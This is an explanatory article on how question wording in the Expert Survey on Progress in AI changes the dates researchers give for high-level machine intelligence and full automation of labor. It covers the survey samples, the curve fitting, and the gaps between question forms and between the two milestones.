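# How question wording changes the dates AI researchers give for human-level AI

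## How the surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which AI researchers estimate, among other things, when machines will be able to do all the work that people do. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the series in four waves (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024) with collaborators at several universities. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the project's page for the newest results, describes the series as the largest and longest-running of its kind.

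Each wave produces a headline year, the year by which researchers as a group think the milestone is as likely as not. That year depends heavily on the wording of the question. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the 2024 wave, the headline year was 2042 when the question concerned every task and 2098 when it concerned every occupation. The answer format also matters, since researchers who name a year for a given probability tend to give earlier dates than researchers who name a probability for a given year. To see why either result is odd, readers need to know exactly what the respondents read, who read which version, and how the surveys turn three numbers from each person into one date.

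### Whom the surveys sample

AI Impacts invites people who recently published at leading AI research venues to take its surveys, because publication lists supply names and usually email addresses. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. From 2023 the list also included the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents |
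|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at all six venues | 2,778 |
| 2024 | 2023 authors at all six venues | 1,580 |

Most invitations go unanswered. The first wave had the highest response rate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports replies from 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 15% for 2023, based on 2,778 replies from the 18,459 addresses that worked, out of 20,066 tried. For 2024, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Counting the failed addresses would lower the 2023 rate only to about 14%, so their exclusion probably doesn't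 explain the drop to 10% a year later.

A low response rate biases a survey if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. To limit this bias, the 2023 team offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation said only that the topic was the future of AI progress, so that strong views about AI risk or timelines would give people little reason to take part. Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the base rate, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Most of the traits they checked had little to do with what respondents believed about HLMI, the survey's main milestone. But people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and researchers in Asia were somewhat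 less likely to answer, which if anything makes the pooled date a little too late.

The change of venues in 2023 seems not to have upset comparisons over time, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample wherever the team checked. The 2024 wave's authors think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the sample comes from.

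All of this matters for whether the survey fairly represents the field, but much less for the two gaps, because those come from comparing people within the same sample.

### The two milestones

The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is strict. "Unaided" excludes a machine that needs human help, and "more cheaply" excludes one that matches a surgeon at ten times the surgeon's cost. "Every" means that HLMI has not arrived if even one task fails to meet the standard.

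The 2016 team adapted its definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose standard was a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The team changed "most" to "every" and "as well as" to "better and more cheaply". Grace and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 paper that surveys with the looser definition should, other things being equal, get earlier dates.

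The other milestone is full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when every occupation meets this definition, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people can. The 2017 paper calls this question "logically similar" to the one about HLMI, with the emphasis on employment. Whether the two describe the same event is disputed, and the blocks of questions around them also differ in ways other than the definitions.

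In the 2023 wording, both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, which no machine could earn by doing the job well. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If machines could drive every truck more safely and cheaply than people, but the law required human drivers for another thirty years, truck driving would count as automatable from the start of those thirty years. Respondents should give that date, not the date when people stop driving trucks.

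### Two ways of asking for a date

For either milestone, a survey can fix some dates and ask how likely the milestone is by each of them, or fix some probabilities and ask when the milestone becomes that likely. ESPAI uses both forms. Each respondent receives one of them and gives three answers. The 2023 wave used the following versions.

| Milestone | Fixed-years question | Fixed-probabilities question |
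|---|---|---|
| HLMI | How likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years? | In how many years will it be 10%, 50% and 90% likely? |
| FAOL | How likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? | In how many years will it be 10%, 50% and 90% likely? |

The 40 in the first row is unusual. Questions about occupations and narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, use 50 years as their furthest point, and the HLMI question was supposed to do the same. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 40 was introduced by mistake in an earlier wave and that they kept it for consistency. The footnote attributes the mistake to "the previous surveys", which suggests that the 2016 HLMI question already used 40, but the 2017 paper lists the first wave's fixed years as 10, 25 and 50. The footnote is perhaps the better guide because it directly addresses the discrepancy, but the exact years in the first wave remain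 slightly uncertain. Both accounts give the same probabilities: 10%, 50% and 90%.

The ten-year mismatch in the last of the three points is trivial for most purposes, but it means that comparing HLMI with FAOL among people who got fixed years is not perfectly like for like.

The 2023 survey assigned respondents to question versions at random. Half were asked about fixed years and half about fixed probabilities. To avoid confusing people, the team kept each person on the same form for the whole questionnaire, including the questions about narrower tasks and single occupations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that some participants got the question about HLMI and others the one about FAOL, with each group split in half between the two forms, making four separate groups.

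The HLMI group was larger than the FAOL group in every wave. In 2023 there were 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. In 2022 there were 461 and 202, and in 2016 there were 259 and 97 before data cleaning. If the FAOL groups split evenly between the two forms of the question, fewer than 50 people answered each form in 2016, compared with nearly 400 in 2023.

Random assignment turns an opinion survey into an experiment. The people given fixed years and the people given fixed probabilities differed only by chance in their optimism, their specialties and how much they had thought about the matter. If the two groups give different dates, and are large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, then the question caused the difference. Many surveys that appear to disagree about AI timelines also differ in whom they asked and in which year, so it is harder to attribute their disagreement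 to the question.

No respondent gives both a probability for 2043 and a year for 50%, and none dates both HLMI and FAOL. The surveys therefore show how wording affects groups, but they cannot show whether any individual's answers would contradict each other.

### One curve behind both forms

An imaginary researcher who fills in the questionnaire in 2023 helps show why the two forms should give the same date. She doesn't know when HLMI will arrive, but she has a view about how likely it is to have arrived by any given year. Plotting that probability against the year gives her cumulative probability curve. The curve starts near zero and never falls, because any future in which HLMI arrives by 2040 is also one in which it arrives by 2050.

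Let her curve pass through these points (the numbers are invented):

| Years ahead | Calendar year | Probability that HLMI has arrived | Form that asks for this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2031 | 10% | Fixed probabilities |
| 10 | 2033 | 14% | Fixed years |
| 20 | 2043 | 38% | Fixed years |
| 25 | 2048 | 50% | Fixed probabilities |
| 40 | 2063 | 75% | Fixed years |
| 58 | 2081 | 90% | Fixed probabilities |

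Suppose a researcher's forecast is a curve F(t), the probability that human-level AI arrives within t years. The fixed-years question asks for F(t) at 10, 20 and 40 years, and she answers 14%, 38% and 75%. The fixed-probabilities question asks for the number of years at which F(t) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and she answers 8, 25 and 58 years. All six answers lie on the same curve.

Her answers in one form therefore limit what she can say in the other, even for somebody who has never seen the whole curve. She gave HLMI a 38% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 75% chance within 40, so her 50% year has to fall between the two. Suppose she had instead given it a 20% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 15. The probability that HLMI has already arrived would then fall from 50% to 20% over five years, which makes no sense. Answers are coherent when they respect the logical relations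 between the events in question.

Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey, described the two forms of the question in the same terms in 2017. An ideal Bayesian agent, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, has a single curve for the probability of each event over time. With a limited number of questions, the two forms pick out different points on that curve, but "otherwise, they are logically equivalent". The team added that their respondents did not treat the two forms as equivalent.

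Coherence requires only that a respondent would express the same belief whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities. A coherent respondent can still be badly wrong about AI, and two coherent respondents can disagree by a century. Respondents also don't need to have a full curve in mind before they receive the survey. Because they were assigned to the two question types at random, the fixed-years group and the fixed-probabilities group should, in aggregate, give about the same curve.

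Some respondents gave inconsistent answers within a single form of the question. In 2023, 196 people gave lower probabilities for later years, and the team deleted those answers as errors. Seven of the 196 also gave fixed-years answers that added up to 100%. Perhaps they read the three dates as competing options and divided their confidence among them, though that is a guess. The 196 were about 7% of the sample, so most people understood that the probabilities accumulate.

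### From three answers to a published date

Respondents give their answers in sets of three. Half of the sets contain probabilities, and the other half contain numbers of years. The survey team combines all the sets into a single curve, the aggregate forecast, and reads the headline date from it.

The team first cleaned the data. Some respondents who should have given a number of years gave a calendar year instead, such as 2033 rather than 10, so the team subtracted 2023. Others wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team replaced with 100,000,000 years. The exact size of that number made no difference to the results.

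The survey team then fits a curve to each respondent's three answers. Three points don't determine the values between or beyond them, so the team assumes the curve is the cumulative curve of a gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times. It starts at zero, rises, and flattens out towards 100%. The shape k sets how the curve bends, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. The imaginary researcher above has k = 2 and θ = 15, so her curve is F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/15)e^(−t/15), which readers can use to check the table. For a real respondent, a computer searches for the k and θ whose curve passes closest to the three answers. In the 2016 wave, "closest" meant the smallest sum of squared errors (least squares). Because only two numbers can be adjusted to fit three points, the curve will usually miss a little.

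A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't fit the beliefs of somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives, whose curve levels off at 70%. Also, because the two forms supply different points, a coherent person whose real curve isn't a gamma could end up with slightly different fitted curves depending on the form she got. The two halves therefore need not match to the year even if everybody is coherent.

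The authors then average the individual curves year by year. An example with three invented respondents shows how this works. The first is the researcher above, whose curve reaches 50% after 25 years. The second respondent's curve reaches 50% after 8 years, and the third's after 101. At 24 years, the three curves give probabilities of roughly 48%, 95% and 6%. These average to 50%, so the group's aggregate forecast is 24 years.

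The combined date comes from averaging the respondents' probabilities for each year, not their dates. The mean of 8, 25 and 101 is about 45 years, and it would have been higher if the slowest respondent had said 500. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of one extreme answer, because each person's probability for a given year must be between 0% and 100%. It is still a choice, and other ways of combining the same answers give different years.

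In the 2023 wave, the average curve crossed 50% in 2047 for HLMI (1,714 answers) and in 2116 for FAOL (774 answers). Both averages give equal weight to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. The survey team used both forms because it had no evidence about which yields more accurate forecasts. A published ESPAI date therefore combines the answers of two groups that were asked in different ways, and it may differ from the date either group alone would have given.

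The 2022 wave's HLMI date first appeared as 2059 and later became 2060 because the team changed some code and improved the data cleaning. That one-year difference is minor, but the assumed shape of the curve may matter more, depending on how far away the date is. In 2023 the HLMI date was 24 years away, between the 20-year and 40-year points for which the fixed-years group had given estimates. The FAOL date was 93 years away, but that group's last question asked about 50 years. Beyond that point, the group's contribution to the average is extrapolated using the tails of the gamma curves.

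The published charts also show a confidence band around the average curve. The researchers calculate it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from their own respondents and measuring how much the average changes. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because individual forecasts had moved closer together. The band can be narrow even when respondents disagree by many decades about when HLMI will come.

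## Asking for a probability gives later dates than asking for a year

The 2023 wave provides the clearest measurement of this gap. Grace and colleagues report that the combined curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50% after 34 years for the half of respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities, and after 17 years for the half who were given probabilities and asked for years. Counted from 2023, those dates are 2057 and 2040. The published date for both halves together is 2047.

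The 17-year gap between the two question forms is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the pooled HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both launched in that period. The change over time still looks real, because even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the pooled 2022 figure of 37 years.

### The gap from 2016 to 2024

The other surveys are less informative about the size of the gap. One of them, from 2019, is not part of the ESPAI series but shares some authors with the 2016 wave. In that survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked machine learning researchers both forms of the question, using a slightly easier milestone than ESPAI's.

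| Survey | Fixed-years date | Fixed-probabilities date | Difference | HLMI answers, both forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Curve only, no date stated | 2057 (raw median) | Fixed probabilities 29% sooner (1% to 49%) | 259 before cleaning |
| 2019 | Not found | Not found | Fixed probabilities 43% sooner (17% to 61%) | 289 |
| 2022 | Not found | Not found | Fixed years later, size not found | 461 |
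| 2023 | 2057 (34 years) | 2040 (17 years) | Fixed probabilities 50% sooner, interval not found | 1,714 |
| 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

A figure marked "Not found" may still exist in an appendix or a data file. AI Impacts has announced the results of the 2024 wave, but no breakdown by question form has been found. Group sizes for each form are also missing, but an even split would put about 857 people in each group in 2023.

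For 2016, Grace and colleagues drew a separate HLMI curve for each question form but did not state where either curve crosses 50%. AI Impacts' blog post about that wave, *some survey results*, gives a date for one form. The median fixed-probabilities respondent put the 50% point in 2057, or 41 years away. That date is a median of raw answers, while the pooled date of 2061 comes from averaged curves, so the difference between them would not measure the effect of the question form.

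The percentages for 2016 and 2019 come from regressions, which estimate how much the question form shifts a respondent's date after adjusting for traits such as region and citation count. The outcome is the logarithm of the number of years until HLMI is 50% likely, so each coefficient can be converted to a ratio between numbers of years. In 2016 the coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.341, which gives a ratio of e^(−0.341), or about 0.71. A date 40 years away under fixed years would therefore be about 28 years away under fixed probabilities. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

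This reading of the 2016 coefficient is probably right, though slightly uncertain because the team standardized the inputs before running the regression. Read the same way, the coefficient for North American respondents implies dates 2.9 times as far off as those from Asian respondents. This is close to the ratio of about 2.5 between the 74 and 30 years that the paper reports elsewhere for those groups.

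The 2019 coefficient was −0.570 on a log scale. Since e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, the fixed-probabilities timelines were 57% as long as the others, or 43% shorter, not "57% shorter" as Zhang and colleagues write.

The 2016 paper reports a statistical test of the difference between the two forms only in its supplement, and critics have mistakenly objected that it gave none. The test, a regression, has a p-value of 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Its interval runs from almost no effect to a halving of the time until the predicted date, so it was reasonable to be unconvinced in 2017.

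The 2019 estimate is further from zero, at 2.9 standard errors, but its authors ask anyone citing it to add a caveat. Their regression tested more than a dozen predictors at once, and none of its significant results would remain significant after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons. A chance result is less of a worry here because the 2016 survey had already found the same effect in the same direction. Averaging the two coefficients, with more weight on the more precise one, gives dates about 35% sooner under fixed probabilities, with an interval of roughly 17% to 50%. This figure is rough because the two regressions used different methods and controls, but zero is well outside the interval.

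The 2023 sample was more than six times as large as the 2016 sample. If individual answers varied about as widely as before, the standard error on the log scale would have fallen from 0.17 to about 0.07. Halving the number of years until human-level AI corresponds to a difference of 0.69 on that scale. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation of the 2023 gap, even without a published interval.

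### A test without fitted curves

All the differences above depend on the fitted gamma curves, which can differ between the two halves even if every respondent's beliefs are coherent. The fixed-years half depends more on the fit, because nobody in it gives the year by which the probability reaches 50%, so that year has to come from the curve.

Comparing raw answers avoids this problem. If a person's probability rises over time, "my 50% year is within 20 years" and "I give at least 50% by 20 years" mean the same thing, so both statements must be true for the same share of people. Because respondents were assigned at random, that share can be measured for the first statement in the fixed-probabilities half and for the second in the fixed-years half.

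Five invented, perfectly coherent respondents show how it works.

| Respondent | Years until 50% likely | Probability within 20 years | Probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 90% | 97% |
| B | 15 | 65% | 85% |
| C | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| D | 60 | 10% | 20% |
| E | 200 | 1% | 3% |

Two of the five people, A and B, have 50% years within 20 years, and the same two are the only ones who give a probability of at least 50% by then. The same reasoning works at other years and other probabilities, so the medians must agree too. C has both the median 50% year, which is 30 years away, and the median probability at 30 years, which is 50%.

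The same guarantee does not hold for averages. The mean of the five 50% years is about 63, largely because of E's answer of 200, but the mean probability is already 51% at 30 years. Comparing these two averages would show a gap of more than 30 years, even though nothing is wrong with the five people's beliefs. The fixed-probabilities answers would also seem later, whereas the surveys find that they are earlier for HLMI.

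The raw medians needed for a real test exist for a small group. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and 49 of them answered the HLMI question again in the same form as before. The fixed-years version in 2019 offered 10, 20 and 40 years. According to a footnote in the 2019 study, the 2016 version did too, which supports the later of the two conflicting accounts of the 2016 wording.

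| Year of answers | Fixed probabilities (27 people): median years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Fixed years (22 people): median probability within 10, 20 and 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17, 47 and 97 | 2%, 10% and 22% |
| 2019 | 20, 40 and 100 | 1%, 4% and 10% |

In the 2019 row, the median person asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. If the two groups held the same beliefs, the median person asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years would have said about 50%, but the median answer was 10%.

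In 2016 the two groups nearly agreed on when the probability would reach 10%. The fixed-probabilities median reached it at 17 years and the fixed-years median at 20. But the fixed-years median was only 22% at 40 years, while the fixed-probabilities median reached 50% at 47 years. For both to lie on one curve, the probability would have to rise by 28 percentage points in seven years after rising by only 12 in the previous 20.

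These contrasts are striking, but the groups are very small. The 2019 medians imply that at least 14 of the 27 people asked for a year (52%) named 40 years or sooner for the 50% point, and that at most 10 of the 22 asked for a probability (45%) gave 50% or more at 40 years. That is no real difference for groups of this size. The true shares could be much further apart, but they can't be calculated from the published medians. The panel's results fit the gap found by the regressions and show that it can appear in raw answers without a fitted curve, but the panel is too small to establish the gap on its own.

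The question form may also have affected whether opinion in the panel seemed to change. Between 2016 and 2019, the fixed-years group moved towards later dates (p = 0.03), while the fixed-probabilities group showed no clear movement (p = 0.86). These are separate tests within each group, so they don't show that the two groups moved differently.

The full 2016 sample would allow a stronger test. The published median for the fixed-probabilities half is 41 years, which could be compared with the median probability that the other half gave for 40 years, but the 2017 paper doesn't report that probability. The raw 2023 answers would be better still, since each half had hundreds of people.

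Rounding makes any such test less precise. Survey answers cluster on numbers like 50%, 10 years and 20 years. A person who thinks the chance is 45% may write 50%, and then counts towards the share giving "at least 50%". The same person, asked for a year, might say 25 years from now and fall outside the 20-year limit. Because many answers fall exactly on the cutoff, the result depends on whether they are included, so an analyst should do the count both with and without them. Rounding can also make two groups seem to agree when both have only picked the same round number. But it can't easily explain a median of 10% where consistent answers would give 50%.

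### Single tasks, and the years on offer

Grace and colleagues reported that question form affected "all our prediction questions" in 2016. The raw medians broadly support this for narrow milestones, such as writing a bestseller.

The supplement to the 2019 survey lists medians by question form for 20 narrow milestones from 2016 and 22 from 2019. Each median comes from the answers of 10 to 29 people. Fixed-years respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016, and for 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in 2019.

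| Milestone | 2016: median years until 50% | 2016: median probability within 10, 20 and 50 years | 2019: median years until 50% | 2019: median probability within 1, 5 and 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25%, 50%, 90% | 10 | 5%, 50%, 85% |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55%, 92%, 99% | 10 | 5%, 50%, 80% |
| Recognize an object after one example | 8 | 25%, 60%, 90% | 10 | 5%, 28%, 60% |
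| Compose a Top 40 song | 10 | 28%, 50%, 90% | 5.5 | 1%, 15%, 60% |
| Transcribe speech | 10 | 70%, 92%, 99% | 5 | 10%, 40%, 80% |
| Write a bestseller | 30 | 1%, 20%, 62% | 15 | 0%, 8%, 20% |

The reversal is clearest for the essay task. In 2016, people asked for a year put the 50% point 7 years away, while those asked for probabilities didn't reach 50% until 20 years. In 2019, people asked for a year put it 10 years away, while those asked for probabilities had already reached 50% at 5 years. The task was a high school essay in the first survey and a college essay in the second, but within each survey both groups read the same description, so that change can't explain the reversal.

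Applying the median test to every listed milestone gives similar results. In 2016 the fixed-years group reached 50% later on 10 of the 20 milestones and earlier on 2. The groups agreed exactly on 3, each time at 10 years and 50%, possibly in part because of rounding. The other 5 were unclear because the fixed-years group's median crossed 50% between two of the years offered or before the first. In 2019 the fixed-years group was later on 3 of the 22 milestones and earlier on 10, with 9 unclear.

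Writing a bestseller is one of the unclear cases in 2016. People asked for a year gave a median of 30 years for a 50% chance. People asked for a probability reached a median of 50% somewhere between 20 and 50 years, which could be earlier or later than 30. The groups clearly differ at the upper end of the forecast, where people asked for a year said that a bestseller would be 90% likely within 50 years, but people asked for the probability at 50 years gave a median of only 62%.

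These counts call for some caution because the groups are small and each respondent in 2019 answered about three milestones, so the results for different milestones aren't independent. Still, a change from 10 against 2 to 3 against 10 is hard to dismiss. The 2019 survey also asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than merely feasible, but both forms used that wording. The obvious difference between the surveys that affected only one form was the set of years offered. Nearer years went with earlier dates, as one would expect if respondents take a cue from the years they see.

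If that is right, "asking for a probability gives later dates" is too general a rule. It applies to questions that list 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years, as the HLMI question always has. The surveys have never offered HLMI respondents only 1, 5 and 10 years, so nobody knows whether the HLMI gap would shrink or reverse under such a list. The 2023 data could make the result for single tasks more precise, because that survey collected around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks, which would mean about 125 people for each wording.

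The gap seems to grow for more distant events when measured in years, but not when measured as a ratio. Among the 2016 milestones where the fixed-years median was exactly 50%, the gap was 3 years for translation (7 against 10) and 15 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (35 against 50). Both gaps are a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio was nearly 3 for the essay and 2 for the song, with no visible tendency to rise for more distant tasks. A roughly constant ratio would mean more years of difference for more distant events, but eight or so noisy medians aren't enough to confirm it. The regressions can't be used to test it either, because using logarithms assumes a constant ratio.

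The evidence for FAOL is weaker. The 2016 statement about all prediction questions presumably covers it, but no source found so far gives separate FAOL dates for the two question forms. The 2017 paper lists median waits of 50, 100 and 200 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, which appear to be the fixed-probabilities answers. The pooled curve crossed 50% after 122 years. The difference is in the expected direction, but it compares a median of answers with an average of curves, the same mistake that made five coherent people look inconsistent.

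The median test would avoid the extrapolation needed to fit curves to forecasts for full automation of labor. For the 2023 survey, it would compare the share of people asked for a year who expected a 50% chance within 50 years or sooner with the share of people asked for a probability who gave at least 50% within 50 years.

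## Asking about all occupations gives later dates than asking about all tasks

In every wave, researchers have put full automation of labor (FAOL) decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The size of the gap is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues reason this way in the 2025 journal version of their paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, and say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

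| Wave | HLMI 10% | FAOL 10% | Gap at 10% | HLMI 50% | FAOL 50% | Gap at 50% | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 (before cleaning) |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |
| 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | Not found |

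The first three rows come from a table in the preprint by Grace and colleagues on the 2023 wave. The last row is a little less certain because it comes from a Portfolio press report, as AI Impacts lists no dates on its page announcing the 2024 results.

Other sources differ from the table by a year or two. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022, the date AI Impacts first published and later revised. For FAOL in 2016, the journal version gives 2136 instead of 2138, probably because of rounding. In their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues report a wait of 122 years in the main text but 120 in the abstract, and adding those to 2016 gives 2138 and 2136.

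Headlines usually use the HLMI date. AI Impacts gave only that date when it announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and admitted that leaving out the FAOL answers was a bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, misdescribes the FAOL date of 2116 as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

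### The gap at 10% and at 50%

In 2023 the dates for all tasks and all occupations were only 10 years apart at 10% probability, but 69 years apart at 50%.

But the early dates are also much closer to the present, and the ratio between the FAOL and HLMI waits is about as large there as at later dates. Counting from 2023, the forecasts gave HLMI a 10% chance within 4 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 14, which is 3.5 times as long. The waits for a 50% chance were 24 and 93 years, a ratio of 3.9. The ratios in 2022 were 4.0 at 10% and 3.7 at 50%, and in 2016 they were 2.2 and 2.7. The ratios at 10% are rough because the published dates are whole years, so an HLMI wait of 4 years could have been anything from about 3.5 to 4.5 before rounding. Still, the 2023 FAOL curve looks much like the HLMI curve stretched to nearly four times its length.

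The 2116 date for FAOL depends heavily on the tails of the fitted gamma curves, but the 10% date doesn't. The 10% date was 14 years away in 2023, between the 10-year and 20-year points for which half of the respondents gave probabilities, and the other half named a year for 10% directly. The gap between the two milestones also appears at 10%, so the tails probably didn't create all of it.

The raw answers from 2016 support this. Among people asked to name a year, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 41 years. For FAOL it was 100 years, apparently from the same form of question. The FAOL group was small, but neither median involves a fitted curve or an average of probabilities, so curve fitting is unlikely to explain the 59-year difference.

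The gap can also be measured as a difference in probability at a single date. The pooled 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The published dates don't include FAOL's chance by that year, but a simple curve gives an estimate. If FAOL has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and reaches 50% after 93 years, its probability after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/93). This formula gives 9.9% at 14 years, almost exactly the published 10%, and about 16% at 24 years, in 2047. By this estimate, one group of researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, while a randomly chosen group of their colleagues gave roughly a one-in-six chance that machines could do every job by then.

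### The narrowing since 2022

Grace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the gap had been more than sixty years in each of the first three waves. It fell from 104 years in 2022 to 69 and then to 56 in 2024, which might suggest that researchers have started to treat the two milestones as more alike.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates shrank from 2022 to 2024 because both waits roughly halved, from 38 to 18 years for HLMI and from 142 to 74 for FAOL. But FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. If anything the ratio has grown since 2016, when it was 2.7, though the 2016 figure depends on few answers.

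The narrowing in years also starts from an unusually large gap in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 26 years later while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Without the 2022 wave, the gaps would be 77, 69 and 56 years, a much gentler decline. Only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022, so part of the peak could be due to chance.

How large a part depends on how much individuals disagree, and AI Impacts notes in its summary of the 2023 wave that they disagreed a lot. It also depends on how steep the average curve is where it crosses 50%. In 2023 the HLMI curve was rising by about 1.4 percentage points a year at that point, while the FAOL curve was rising by less than 0.4. (Both slopes come from the constant-chance formula above, with 24 years in place of 93 for HLMI.) If the sample's average probability were one percentage point too low by chance, the HLMI date would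 shift by less than a year and the FAOL date by almost three. In 2022, when the FAOL curve was even flatter, the same error would have shifted the FAOL date by about four years.

If the probabilities that individuals give for a particular year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of 202 people would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way, which would give the 2022 FAOL date a margin of about 20 years. With 774 people, the 2023 date would have a margin of about 7 years. The standard deviation is assumed, not measured, but it is probably not far off for answers that can range from 0% to 100%.

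On these assumptions, the gap fell by 35 years between 2022 and 2023, give or take about 21. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, but the true fall could have been as small as 14 years. The rise of 27 years between 2016 and 2022 has a margin of error of more than 30 years, so there may have been no real change. The change from 69 to 56 years in 2024 can't be judged this way without the group sizes.

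Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers, to check whether each date moved between 2022 and 2023. They included only people who received the fixed-probabilities question. Both moves were statistically significant (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and p = 0.0052 for FAOL). Neither result shows that the gap between the two dates narrowed, because that would require testing whether one date moved further than the other.

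These margins, like the confidence bands on the published charts, reflect only chance variation in who answered, not the choices made in the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the individual curves and combining them both require judgment. A different choice of curve could change the FAOL date a lot. The exact size of the gap in any wave is therefore much less certain than the fact that there is one.

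### Truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers

Before the survey asks respondents about all occupations (FAOL), it asks them when four particular occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. It then asks them to think of an existing occupation that will be among the last to become automatable, and to estimate when that will happen.

Grace and colleagues published the most detailed dates for these occupations in their paper on the 2016 wave. The table shows how many years after 2016 each milestone becomes 50% likely, with respondents grouped by where they took their first degree.

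| Milestone | All respondents | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 (2027) | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 15 (2031) | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 37 (2053) | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| HLMI | 45 (2061) | Not found | 74 | 30 |
| AI researcher | Not found | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| FAOL | 122 (2138) | 131 | 169 | 104 |

Across all respondents, the dates for automating truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons come before the date for HLMI, as they should if a machine that can do every task can do those jobs. The date for automating AI researchers comes after it. No pooled date for AI researchers has been found, but the regional figures suggest that it fell between 2096 and 2140, at least 35 years after the pooled HLMI date. North American respondents put the automation of AI research 50 years after HLMI, and Asian respondents put it 79 years after.

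Perhaps the strangest result in the 2016 data is the late date respondents gave for their own job, AI research. A date for all occupations could be very late because respondents imagine some obscure job that machines never quite master, but that can't explain a late date for one job they know well. If AI research consists of tasks, HLMI by definition includes the ability to do all of them. The regional figures of 50 and 79 years come from small groups, so they are only rough estimates.

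The Asian column also oddly puts AI researchers at 109 years and all occupations at 104, even though AI research is itself an occupation and machines can't automate all occupations before they automate that one. A small sample can't produce this reversal by itself, because if the same people answered both questions, and no one's curve for all occupations was ever above their curve for AI researchers, the average curves couldn't cross either. Some respondents may have given incoherent answers, or a few may have skipped one of the questions. The fitted curves may also have crossed after year 50, where the fixed-years half gave no answers.

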